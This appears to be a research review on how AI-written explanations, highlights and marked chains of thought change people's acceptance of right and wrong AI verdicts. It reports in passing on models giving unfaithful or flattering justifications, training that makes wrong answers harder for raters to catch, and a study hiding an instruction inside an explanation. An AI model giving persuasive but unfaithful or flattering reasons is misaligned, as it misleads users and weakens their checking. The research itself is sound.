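# Free-text explanations from AI systems and how they affect people's checking of claims

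## What free-text explanations are and what it means to check a claim

When someone asks an AI system whether a claim is true, the reply usually gives a verdict, such as "true" or "false", and reasons for it in ordinary sentences. Researchers call those sentences a free-text explanation, or a free-text rationale. Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and other chatbots, can write such reasons for nearly any claim. Older methods in explainable AI, the field that tries to make automated decisions understandable, more often marked the words in a document that most influenced a prediction.

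People want reasons from a chatbot because it can be wrong, and they often know too little to notice. To test whether the reasons help, researchers typically show one group of participants the verdict alone and another group the verdict with an explanation, then compare how the groups respond to right and wrong verdicts. The results depend on the form of the explanation and on how the researchers define help.

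### Highlights, free text and structured explanations

Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), in *Teach Me to Explain*, reviewed 65 datasets of explanations for language tasks and sorted the explanations into three types. A highlight consists of the words, phrases or sentences in the input that account for the answer. It should be compact, and it should be sufficient, meaning that the marked words alone support the answer. Some researchers also want highlights to be comprehensive, meaning that nothing left unmarked would support the answer. A free-text explanation can use any words, whether or not they appear in the input. A structured explanation uses ordinary language but follows a set form, such as a chain of single facts leading to the answer. The WorldTree datasets explain elementary-school science questions this way, with about six facts per question.

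In one of the review's examples, the task is to say whether two sentences about a white race dog contradict each other. In one sentence the dog runs on a track, and in the other it runs around its yard. A highlight could mark "track" and "yard". The free-text explanation is "A race track is not usually in someone's yard." Neither sentence states that fact, and the contradiction does not follow without it.

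The same difference appears when the task is to check a claim. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT ten paragraphs from Wikipedia and asked whether it was true that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. ChatGPT correctly answered that it was, and explained in a paragraph that Voyager 2 was the only spacecraft to visit, that it flew past on August 25, 1989, and that Neptune has 14 known moons.

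One of the Wikipedia passages describes a spacecraft's trip past Neptune and two of its moons. For the claim that Voyager 2 is the only spacecraft to have visited Neptune, a highlight could mark the words "came within 4,400 km of Neptune's atmosphere on 25 August". A reader can quickly confirm that those words are in the source, but still has to decide that a close pass counts as a visit, identify the spacecraft, and establish that no other has made the trip. Unless a source states that Voyager 2 is the only visitor, there is nothing to highlight for the last step, because the claim rests partly on an absence. Wiegreffe and Marasović found the same difficulty in a dataset of online comments, where the label "no personal attack" is justified by a lack of offensive words, which can't be highlighted.

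ChatGPT's paragraph, by contrast, contains the whole inference (one visitor, 14 moons, therefore true), so a reader who disagrees can see which step to dispute. But the reader has no evidence for the facts beyond the paragraph itself. The figure of 14 moons was right in 2023, but astronomers now know of 16. The verdict is still correct. In other cases the facts were never right. Si and colleagues also used a false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in wins in major league history, when he actually ranks fifth. When they asked ChatGPT for an explanation supporting the claim, it gave the third-place ranking as a fact from Wikipedia. Highlighting only the Wikipedia passages could also have misled readers, by marking something irrelevant or leaving out a qualification, but it could not have invented a ranking.

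Free text can also fail by adding nothing. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, call an explanation vacuous if it only joins the question and the answer into one sentence. Asked where mushrooms keep fresh, a system answers "refrigerator" and explains that mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator. To detect this, they trained two models to predict the answer, one from the vacuous sentence alone and one from the vacuous sentence together with the explanation under test. The score is the gain in log-probability:

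REV = log g(y | r, b) − log g′(y | b)

Here y is the answer, r the explanation, b the vacuous sentence, and g and g′ are the two models. A score of zero means that the explanation adds nothing relevant, and a negative score means that it does not support the answer. A positive score does not mean that the answer is correct, because an explanation can add plenty of new information in support of a wrong answer. Chen and colleagues therefore present the measure as a supplement to accuracy, not a replacement for it.

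### True, plausible and faithful

Three questions about the claim and its explanation are easy to confuse. The first is whether the claim is true, which depends on the facts about Neptune. The second is whether the explanation is plausible, meaning that a reader finds it convincing. The third is whether the explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the system actually reached its answer. Answering the first two questions doesn't answer the third.

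Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warned against treating plausibility as a sign of faithfulness. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) calls an explanation plausible if it convinces people of the system's answer, whether or not that answer is right.

An explanation can help people check a claim without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. The highlights reveal nothing about how the system works, yet people who use it make better decisions, because the explanations look sensible next to right answers and silly next to wrong ones. A checker only needs wrong answers to come with worse-looking explanations. A faithful explanation can also be useless for checking, if it accurately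 reflects reasoning that starts from a false premise the reader cannot spot.

Faithfulness matters more to some people than it does to a checker. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the explanation for the system's real reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, because the defendant has a stake in the actual grounds for the prediction. A checker mainly needs to know whether the claim is true, though a faithful explanation may help indirectly, for example by revealing that the system ignored the source and answered from memory.

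There is also a practical reason not to read a chatbot's explanation as a record of its workings, which is that the question can fix the conclusion in advance. Si and colleagues also asked ChatGPT to explain why the Neptune claim was false, so its reply could only argue for that conclusion. The reply inferred from proposals for future missions that more than one spacecraft had already visited, and it treated 14 moons as a contradiction of "more than 13". Si and colleagues call a pair of such texts, one for an answer and one against it, a contrastive explanation, although elsewhere the term usually means an explanation of why a system gave one answer instead of another.

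It is less clear whether ordinary explanations, where the system picks its own verdict, are faithful. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) give three reasons for doubt. A language model has no access to the internal process that produced its answer; asking for an explanation may change the answer; and models can write coherent justifications shaped by bias, invention or a tendency to flatter the user. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) proposes calling these explanations "exoplanations", because they are more output of the same kind as the answer and don't show the mechanism that produced it. That may go too far, since *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that explanations from every model it tested helped other models predict the explained model's behavior, with gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, so they must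 carry some information about how it decides.

Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend that decision-makers evaluate explanations as arguments, and add that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one. The second point seems too strong for checking claims. If the reader can inspect every step of an argument, its quality depends on those steps, however the machine came to write it. The problem is steps the reader cannot inspect, such as a claim about the number of moons.

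A verdict can be correct even when the explanation for it is wrong. Si and colleagues put the accuracy of ChatGPT's explanations at 78%, but they graded only the verdicts, not the reasoning. Some of the 78% may have contained faulty reasoning, and a careful reader who noticed it might reject a correct verdict.

### Counting right and wrong acceptances

People over-rely on an AI when they accept a wrong verdict and under-rely on it when they reject a correct one. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured how appropriately people relied on AI advice. Sixteen reported the accuracy of people's final decisions, thirteen reported over-reliance, and only eight reported under-reliance. Accuracy alone does not show which kind of mistake people made. How often people agree with the AI is even less informative, because it counts agreement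 with correct and incorrect answers together. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that past studies often address this by measuring reliance on good and bad outputs separately.

With both rates in hand, one can ask about discrimination: how well a person separates correct AI answers from wrong ones, as distinct from how often the person accepts answers overall. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) builds its definition of reliance on this distinction. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, handle it with signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology for studying how people tell a signal from noise. They treat the share of correct advice that a person follows as the hit rate and the share of wrong advice followed as the false alarm rate. The usual measure of discrimination is then

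d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Someone who follows good and bad advice equally often has a d′ of zero, whether that person is trusting or suspicious.

Calibration is the match between how sure people say they are and how often they are right. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) showed how an explanation can disturb it. In the study, 27 people solved visual pattern puzzles in stages. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% once they saw the AI's answer. After they also saw an explanation, either a heat map or a paragraph of text, their accuracy was 48.8%, but their average confidence had risen from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale.

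For a true-or-false task, the two acceptance rates and the AI's own accuracy determine how often people end up right. Let p be the AI's accuracy, a the share of its correct verdicts that people accept, and b the share of its wrong verdicts that they accept. People are right when they accept a correct verdict or reject a wrong one, so

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

Suppose that an AI system gives verdicts on 100 claims and gets 80 right (p = 0.8), and that adding explanations raises a from 0.70 to 0.85 and b from 0.4 to 0.6.

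| | Verdict alone | Verdict with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts accepted, out of 80 | 56 (70%) | 68 (85%) |
| Wrong verdicts accepted, out of 20 | 8 (40%) | 12 (60%) |
| AI errors caught, out of 20 | 12 (60%) | 8 (40%) |
| Right decisions, out of 100 | 68 | 76 |

Accuracy rises by eight points, but the share of AI errors that people catch falls from 60% to 40% on the same claims. People's ability to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones hardly changes, with d′ at 0.78 in both columns. The explanations only made people more willing to accept whatever the system produced, which raised accuracy because the system was usually right.

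If the AI were right only half the time, the same changes in a and b would lower accuracy from 65% to 62.5%. In general, extra trust raises accuracy only when p times the increase in a exceeds (1 − p) times the increase in b. When p is 0.8, a one-point increase in a offsets up to a four-point increase in b. Two experiments could therefore find the same effect on behaviour but opposite effects on accuracy, only because one used an AI system that was right more often.

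By the same formula, someone who accepted all 100 verdicts without reading anything would get 80 right, more than in either column. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) make this objection to overall accuracy as a measure of explanations in *Justified or Just Convincing?*. They propose a measure called "error verifiability", which sorts answers into four groups by whether the answer is correct and whether a rater judges it correctly without the explanation. The score is the average of the raters' success rates with the explanation in each group, weighted equally. Accepting every answer scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

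On a multiple-choice question, a person can reject the AI's wrong answer and then pick another wrong one, so (1 − b) must be replaced by the share of AI errors that people replace with the right answer. The formula also does not account for what people thought beforehand. Someone who already believed the Neptune claim and then accepts the verdict "true" may not have relied on the AI. In most of the experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis, participants therefore answer once before the advice appears and again after it.

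Berger and colleagues include the person's first answer in their version of the formula. Across ten datasets, they found that people who disagreed with correct AI advice switched to it only 34% of the time, while people who disagreed with wrong advice kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. These people lost more by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice, so a rise in acceptance is not always a bad sign. It becomes worrying when acceptance of wrong verdicts rises as much as acceptance of correct ones.

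### Two expectations about reasons

One hope is that explanations help people spot errors. According to *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a rationale lets people assess the logic behind the advice, whereas without one they could only compare the advice with their own intuitions. If so, explanations should raise a and lower b. Alternatively, fluent explanations may persuade people whether or not the answer is right, in which case a and b should both rise.

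*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* gives little support to the hopeful view that explanations help people catch errors. People followed correct advice 74.6% of the time with explanations and 69.9% without. They overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Appropriate reliance still rose overall because people followed correct advice more often.

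Cohen and colleagues got much more encouraging results with logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, than with visual puzzles. The AI's answers were right 60% of the time. Participants who saw only the answer agreed with 62.5% of the correct answers and corrected 27.5% of the errors. Those who also saw explanations by ChatGPT-5 agreed with 89.2% of the correct answers and corrected 47.5% of the errors. Accuracy was 48.5% without explanations and 72.5% with them, as the multiple-choice version of the formula predicts (0.6 × 0.892 + 0.4 × 0.475 = 0.725). Each condition had only 20 participants, and even with explanations they failed to correct more than half of the errors. Still, agreement with correct answers and correction of errors both rose, which persuasion alone would not produce.

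Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, found the opposite pattern with 320 participants. Participants predicted from a short table of facts whether a student had passed a course, or whether a person earned more than a certain income. Free-text explanations made them follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, and their accuracy did not change measurably.

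Training may make models more persuasive. Zhu and colleagues tested one open model, Tulu 3.1, before and after a stage of training that steers a model towards preferred responses. They looked at school arithmetic problems where the model was wrong and AI raters had failed to catch the error from the answer alone. Before this stage, the raters caught 72% of these errors when they could see the model's written working. After it, they caught 60%. The raters were language models, so this is indirect evidence about people. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the training polished the model's responses generally, including the working behind wrong answers.

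Differences between the tasks may explain much of the disagreement. The answer to an LSAT question follows from the text, so a reader can check each step of an explanation against it. A table of study hours and family background doesn't settle whether a particular student passed, so a reader can judge only whether the explanation sounds likely. The Neptune claim falls somewhere in between, because a reader can see that 14 is more than 13 but can't confirm from the paragraph alone that Neptune has 14 moons.

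## Highlights and written reasons compared on the same decisions

A fair comparison of highlights and free text would show each form to a different group of people while keeping the claims, the AI answers and the information in the explanations the same. Few experiments come close to this design, partly because the two forms suit different tasks.

### Reviews and law school questions

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, used highlights for one kind of task and written reasons for another. They were looking for complementary performance, where a person and an AI system together are more accurate than either alone. Earlier studies had reported that explanations helped, but with AI systems that were much better than the people they advised. In one of them, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% of the time with the AI's help,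 but the AI alone did so 87.0% of the time.

Bansal and colleagues chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as a person, so that people would have something to contribute. In one task, participants judged whether beer reviews were mostly positive or mostly negative, and in another they did the same for book reviews. Each of these tasks had 50 reviews, and the AI was right on 84% of them. The third task had 20 LSAT questions, of which the AI got 65% right. The researchers recruited 1,626 crowd workers and ended up with about 100 in each condition. Everyone who worked with the AI saw its answer and a confidence score, and some also saw an explanation. After each item, participants learned whether they had been right.

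For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI, as estimated by LIME, a widely used tool. Bansal and colleagues doubted that highlights could convey a logical contradiction, so for the LSAT they used one or two written sentences. They took the reasons for the correct options from a test preparation book. The book had none for the wrong options, so one of the researchers wrote an equally short argument for each, in the same tone.

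People working with the AI were more accurate than either alone on all three tasks, but the explanations did not measurably improve accuracy. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and people who also saw highlights were right 88% of the time.

Two opposite changes lay behind these flat averages. Explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right but, on the beer reviews and LSAT questions, less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, highlights raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. About 30% of the book participants said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% on the LSAT. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the book participants had seen the AI make obvious mistakes and stopped trusting it.

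Agreement with wrong answers probably rose for several reasons. The explanations supported only the AI's own answer. If a review opened with praise and ended in complaint, and the AI called it positive, the AI highlighted the praise, and a hurried reader could stop there. In a pilot study, highlighting the words for both sides weakened the effect. Participants also saw the AI's answer before forming their own view, and people tend to stay close to the first opinion they meet. Psychologists have also found that people assume a speaker is truthful unless something makes them suspicious. A low confidence score can make them suspicious, but a tidy argument usually doesn't. Only 2% of the LSAT participants described using the explanation to check the AI's reasoning.

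This LSAT result seems to conflict with the one from Cohen and colleagues, whose participants corrected more of the AI's errors when they could read ChatGPT-5's explanations. The way Bansal and colleagues wrote their explanations may explain the difference. They matched the arguments for wrong and right options in style and length, so readers could not use either to tell them apart. If ChatGPT-5's explanations are less convincing for wrong answers than for right ones, Cohen and colleagues' participants had a clue that Bansal and colleagues' participants lacked. The comparison groups also differed. Without explanations, Cohen and colleagues' participants saw only the answer, while Bansal and colleagues' participants also saw the AI's confidence, which gives some help in deciding when to doubt it.

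On the beer reviews, more people rated the AI's help useful when it came with good explanations, though their accuracy was no better. The share was 70% when a researcher had picked the highlighted phrases and the display gave both sides in doubtful cases, compared with 57% when the display showed only the confidence score.

Both highlights and written reasons can make people agree more with an AI's answers, whether those answers are right or wrong. The experiment doesn't show which has the larger effect, because no one saw highlights on an LSAT question or written reasons on a beer review.

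### News articles and fact-checkers' summaries

In *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*, Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024) compared highlights and written reasons on the same news articles. They asked 406 crowd workers and 27 journalists to rate the truthfulness of eight articles before and after seeing a score that appeared to come from an AI fact-checker. The researchers had set the scores themselves and made two of them wrong, labeling one true article as fake and one fake article as true.

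One group saw only the score. A second group saw the score, a grade for how hard the article was to read, and highlights in two colors, one for passages that bore on the article's truthfulness and one for emotional language. The third group saw the score and a short free-text explanation. People produced both kinds of explanation. The researchers marked the highlights by hand and took the free text from sources such as the summaries on Snopes, a fact-checking website.

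Averaged over all three versions, the crowd workers' accuracy rose from 73% to 82% after they saw the AI's score, while the journalists' rose from 88% to 89%. Schmitt and colleagues also report that free text brought lay people close to the journalists' level, but the evidence for this is weak. Journalists were significantly more accurate than crowd workers in the highlight group (p = 0.02) and not in the free-text group (p = 0.32), but the difference wasn't significant in the group with the score alone either (p = 0.06). Each version had at most ten journalists, so the tests could easily have missed a real gap. The tests also don't compare crowd workers who saw free text with those who saw highlights, which is the comparison needed to tell whether free text helped them more.

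Even a clear advantage for free text would be hard to interpret, because the written explanations could include facts from outside the article, such as what a fact-checker had found about the event. The highlights could only mark words already in the article, and a false article does not usually contain the evidence against it. A reader who did better with the written explanations may have needed the extra fact, and might have done just as well with a quotation from its source.

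On the two mislabeled articles, both groups became less accurate after seeing the AI's score, and the crowd workers followed it further than the journalists did. Schmitt and colleagues conclude that free text in particular encouraged blind trust. But their analysis of blind trust compares kinds of article and kinds of participant, not the three versions, so it does not show which form of explanation made people more likely to follow wrong scores.

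*Beyond Transparency* (Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up analysis of the same experiment, found that people felt similarly about the two forms. On a seven-point scale for usefulness, participants gave free text an average of 6.3 and highlights 6.1, a difference that could be due to chance. They did want some explanation. Of those who had seen only the score, 20.3% asked for more detail on how the AI had reached it, compared with 10.0% of those who had seen highlights and 8.3% of those who had seen free text. Accuracy varied more from person to person with free text, perhaps because people interpreted the sentences differently.

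Robbemond, Inel and Gadiraju (2022) compared a wider range of forms, giving each participant one of six kinds of explanation for a credibility judgment, made up of text, audio, graphics or combinations of these. Participants made more accurate judgments when graphics were combined with text or audio than with any single form, and they trusted the combinations more. Combining forms may help because people get the overall picture from the graphic and its meaning from the words. But accuracy and trust would also both rise if people simply accepted more answers from a system that was usually right, so the result does not show whether they caught more errors.

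### Predicting which students drop out

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, measured acceptance of the AI's right and wrong answers separately. They gave 283 people the records of 15 university students in Portugal, including grades, family background and unpaid fees, and asked whether each student would graduate or drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. The AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases.

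One group saw no explanation. The others learned how much each item in the record had counted for or against graduation. Of these, one saw red and green highlights in the data table, another saw a bar chart, and a third read several paragraphs that ChatGPT wrote from the importance scores.

Overall, accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after people saw the AI's suggestion. The cases where the AI disagreed with a participant's first choice are revealing. Switching was a good idea if that choice was wrong, but over-reliance if it was right.

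| | Switched to a correct AI answer | Switched to a wrong AI answer |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, all conditions | 48% | 34% |
| Text, no experience with AI | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Text, some experience with AI | 51.1% | 36.9% |
| Bar chart, some experience with AI | 53.0% | 59.0% |

People new to AI who read the text switched to the AI's answer about three times in four, almost regardless of whether the AI was right. Experienced users who read the same text switched much less often, and their rate was 14 points higher when the AI was right than when it was wrong. The gap was the same for the whole sample, so the text did not make them unusually good at spotting errors. Experience did not protect people in general, because experienced users who saw bar charts switched to wrong answers more often than to right ones.

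These percentages rest on few cases. The right-hand column includes only trials in which the AI was wrong and the participant's first choice was correct. The AI made only four errors, so each participant could contribute at most four trials. Spillner and colleagues designed the study for other questions and did not test statistically whether experience affected responses to right suggestions differently from responses to wrong ones. They did test switching overall. Among people without AI experience, text multiplied the odds of switching by about 6.5 compared with no explanation, though plausible values range from 2 to nearly 22. Bar charts multiplied the odds by about 4.9 and highlights by 1.5, but the result for highlights could be due to chance.

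Spillner and colleagues tested text and highlights with different AI systems, so their results do not establish that sentences persuade people and highlights do not. The groups with highlights and with no explanation came from an earlier round, in which the researchers decided the AI's suggestions in advance and then derived importance scores to fit them. The groups with text and with bar charts came from a later round that used a real statistical model. The difference between those two groups is small.

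The text also went beyond the importance scores. In an example from Spillner and colleagues, the scores indicated that an unemployment rate of 8.9 when the student enrolled counted slightly in favor of graduation. ChatGPT added that this suggested a fairly stable economy, which might have helped the student find part-time work. Nothing in the model supports this explanation. A bar chart leaves the reader to wonder why the unemployment rate should matter, which may lead them to doubt the model. ChatGPT's explanation removed a cue that might have made the reader suspicious.

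It is unclear how much of the text people read. The example is about 270 words long, which would take most readers a minute, yet half of all final decisions in the study took less than six seconds. The researchers also hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer in one of the explanations, and 87% of participants missed it. That case was the easiest of the 15, and the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, so people had little reason to read on. They spent about twice as long when the AI disagreed with them, and about four times as long with text as with no explanation. They may have read the explanations when it mattered, or skimmed them and taken their length as a sign that the AI had good reasons.

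### Turning highlights into sentences

Some researchers have tried to combine the precision of highlights with the readability of sentences by verbalizing saliency maps. A saliency map scores each word in a text by how much it pushed the AI towards its answer, and is usually shown as a heat map with stronger colors for higher scores. Verbalizing the map means putting those scores into words.

Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Map Verbalization*, tried two ways of doing this. One was a program that searches the text for high-scoring words and phrases and inserts them into ready-made sentences. Since a sentence that mentioned every word would be unreadable, the program has to choose, and the researchers measured how much of the map survives:

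coverage = total score of the words mentioned ÷ total score of all the words

with every score counted as positive. The other way was to give GPT-3.5, an earlier model behind ChatGPT, the text with each word's score in brackets after it, and ask for an explanation.

GPT-3.5 wrote much more natural sentences than the program. It grouped words by meaning, noting for example that several of them suggested positive emotions. It also made mistakes that the program could not make, such as presenting low-scoring words as important. In one film review, it changed "good premise" to "bad premise", which reversed the reviewer's opinion.

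Ten people with a background in computational linguistics then compared the sentences with heat maps. They had to guess what the AI had predicted, not decide whether to accept its answer. A correct guess means that the explanation conveyed the AI's conclusion, whether or not that conclusion was right. The researchers had removed the predicted label and close synonyms from GPT-3.5's sentences to avoid giving the answer away.

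| | Heat map | Template sentences | GPT-3.5 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews: correct guesses | 90.8% | 87.5% | 94.1% |
| Film reviews: correct guesses when the AI was wrong | 74.5% | 63.9% | 84.7% |
| News topics: correct guesses | 79.8% | 79.5% | 77.6% |
| News topics: correct guesses when the AI was wrong | 70.2% | 69.4% | 64.5% |
| News topics: ease of understanding, out of 7 | 5.02 | 4.90 | 5.77 |

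On film reviews, people guessed the AI's predictions, including its mistakes, best with sentences written by GPT-3.5. On news articles, which the AI sorted into four topics, people guessed worst with the same kind of sentences, even though they rated them the easiest to understand and the most helpful for guessing. Readers cannot tell from a clear, sensible sentence that it misreports the scores behind it, and their ratings did not reveal the problem either.

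People were worse at guessing the AI's answer when it was wrong, whichever form of explanation they saw. Feldhus and colleagues suggest that people who can see an article is about business find it hard to accept that the AI labelled it as something else, regardless of the explanation. That reluctance may help someone who is checking the AI's answer.

### Marking the facts inside a written answer

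A chain of thought is an answer that a model works out in written steps, and highlighted chain of thought adds marks to it. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) prompted models to repeat the question with its key facts marked, then write the steps with a matching mark wherever they used one of those facts. On screen, each fact has the same color in the question and in the answer. If a question says that a shop sold 40 apples, a reader can quickly see where the calculation uses the number 40.

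To test whether this helps people check, the researchers collected 120 such answers to arithmetic and reading questions, half of them correct. They made a second version of each by deleting only the marks. Each of 63 students saw ten answers, either all with marks or all without, and had up to two minutes to decide whether each was correct.

| | Without marks | With marks |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 62.4 seconds | 47.3 seconds |
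| Correct answers accepted | 78.8% | 84.5% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 27.8% | 45.2% |

The marks made students faster, but also led them to accept far more wrong answers. Acceptance of wrong answers rose about three times as much as acceptance of correct ones. The marks made students readier to accept answers in general and also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their d′, a measure of that ability, fell from 1.39 to 1.14 when computed from the average acceptance rates.

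Nguyen and colleagues argue that the marks would still raise accuracy in ordinary use, because models are right much more often than half the time. The marks raise acceptance of correct answers by 5.7 points and of wrong ones by 17.4, so by the accuracy formula from the previous section, they increase overall accuracy only if the model is right more than about 75% of the time. If the model is right 90% of the time, accuracy would rise from about 78% to about 82%. But if 100 of 1,000 answers were wrong, people would accept 45 of those 100 with the marks and 28 without. Anyone who checks answers to catch errors would be better off without the marks, however accurate the model is.

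A likely reason is that the marks only show where the numbers in the answer came from. The 40 may indeed come from the question even when the answer is wrong, because a model can copy every number correctly and then subtract where it should have added. A reader who sees the colors match may feel that the checking is done. Nguyen and colleagues compare the effect to misleading citations, which make an answer look grounded without supporting it. It is also possible that the marks led people to hurry, and that they would have caught more errors if they had taken the full minute. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, and individual students varied widely, with standard deviations of 20 to 30 percentage points.

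### Format, content and length

In most of these experiments, something else changed along with the format.

| Study | Both forms on the same items? | What differed besides the format |
|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues | No | The task |
| Schmitt and colleagues | Yes | Outside facts in the free text, a readability grade with the highlights |
| Spillner and colleagues | Yes | Length, invented reasons in the text, a different AI behind the highlights |
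| Feldhus and colleagues | Yes | How many words the explanation mentioned, added meaning from GPT-3.5 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Yes | Nothing |

Nguyen and colleagues ran the most tightly controlled comparison, since both groups read the same words by the same author. But they compared plain text with highlighted text, so their result shows what highlights add to text, not how text compares with highlights alone.

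The study by Feldhus and colleagues comes closest to testing format alone, because it compares heat maps with template sentences. Both report only importance scores, although the sentences leave out the lower ones. On news topics, people guessed the AI's prediction correctly about equally often with either format, and found the two about equally easy to understand. On film reviews, they guessed slightly better with the heat map. Ratings rose sharply only with GPT-3.5, which added associations and context. The content of an explanation therefore seems to matter more than whether it is written in sentences. Ten participants are too few to settle this, but in the study using student records, text and bar charts based on the same model also had similar effects on switching.

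What an explanation says can affect how well it works. *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (2025), which did not compare formats, reports two online experiments, on Covid-19 and politics. They compared explanations based on the content of misinformation, "social" explanations, and both together. The explanations generally helped people detect misinformation, but how much they helped depended on whether the content and social explanations agreed.

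In a better experiment, researchers would take one set of right and wrong answers and write a free-text explanation for each, using only facts stated in a source. They would then highlight the passages that state those facts, keep the two versions about equally long, and count how many right and wrong answers people accepted with each version. This would work for claims that a source can state outright, such as the number of Neptune's moons, but usually not for claims that rest on an absence, such as that only one spacecraft has visited the planet. For those claims, the format also determines what the explanation can contain.

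## Mazes and quiz questions: when an explanation makes checking easier

Most of the explanations in these experiments gave people a reason to agree with an answer but no quick way to check it. Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that this is why explanations so rarely help. They argue that an explanation improves the decisions people make with an AI only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer with less effort than solving the problem themselves.

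### Checking an answer instead of solving the problem

Suppose a person asks an AI whether a maze has a route from its entrance to its exit, and the AI answers yes. If the AI gives only that answer, the person can trust it, ignore it or solve the maze. If the AI also draws its route, the person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, where finding a solution may take an enormous search but checking one is quick. One such problem is to color the points of a network with three colors so that no two connected points match. A person can check a proposed coloring by looking at each connection once.

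Good checks can make even a poor AI useful. Fok and Weld imagine a person who labels images correctly 80% of the time, helped by an AI that is right only 10% of the time but whose explanations always reveal whether it is right. The person accepts the right answers and works out the rest alone, so

accuracy = p + (1 − p) × h

where p is the AI's accuracy and h is the person's accuracy alone. That gives 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82%. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, the same person would reach 96%. The formula assumes that people do as well on the problems the AI gets wrong as on the others, which is optimistic if both find the same problems hard.

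Fok and Weld point out that highlights in a review don't work like a route through a maze. When the AI highlights the praise in a review that ends in complaint, as in Bansal and colleagues' experiment, the reader can check its answer only by reading the rest, which is the original task. Predicting whether a defendant will reoffend is harder still, because the outcome depends partly on things neither the person nor the AI can see. Spotting a bad explanation may not help much either, because the AI may be right for the wrong reason, so the person still has to solve the problem from scratch.

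Psychologists who study groups had made a similar distinction decades earlier. A group can solve a math puzzle if just one member has the right answer and can demonstrate it, and the others know enough to recognize a correct solution. On a matter of taste or judgment, no answer can be shown to be correct, so the group has to settle for agreement.

Fok and Weld tabulated 29 results from earlier studies to support their argument. They judged that the explanations allowed verification in five cases, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other cases there was no such gain. The remaining three showed a gain, but people did as well when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

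The pattern may look neater than it is, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification when the results were already public. They put Bansal and colleagues' LSAT explanations in the group that did not allow it, yet ChatGPT-5's LSAT explanations helped Cohen and colleagues' participants correct errors. Verifiability evidently depends on the particular explanation as well as the task, so it is hard to predict which explanations will allow verification.

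Fok and Weld also object to calling every accepted wrong answer over-reliance. Someone who is right 60% of the time is sensible to accept advice from an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, even when the advice turns out to be wrong. Fok and Weld would instead ask whether the AI was more likely than the person to be right. That standard is fair when the person has no way to check the answer, but when they do, the share of wrong answers accepted is still the best sign of whether the check worked.

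### Five experiments with mazes

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) directly varied how much effort checking took, in five experiments with 731 people recruited online. Participants worked out which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% people scored alone in pilot studies. Whenever the AI was wrong, its explanation showed a route that went through a wall, so an attentive reader could always find the error.

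The researchers reported over-reliance but not how often people accepted correct suggestions, so these experiments supply only half of the usual pair of figures.

The first experiment used easy mazes (a grid of 10 by 10), medium ones (25 by 25) and hard ones (50 by 50), and half of the 340 participants saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When people saw only the AI's suggested answer, they accepted more wrong answers on medium mazes than on easy ones. The highlighted route made no measurable difference on easy or medium mazes, but on hard ones it reduced over-reliance and raised overall accuracy. An easy maze takes so little effort to solve that a route saves hardly any work.

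The second experiment varied how much effort it took to read the explanation. Another 170 people got the route as written directions ("left, left, up, right, down" and so on) beside the maze. They accepted more wrong suggestions on medium and hard mazes than people who had seen the highlighted route. The directions made no measurable difference at any level of difficulty compared with no explanation.

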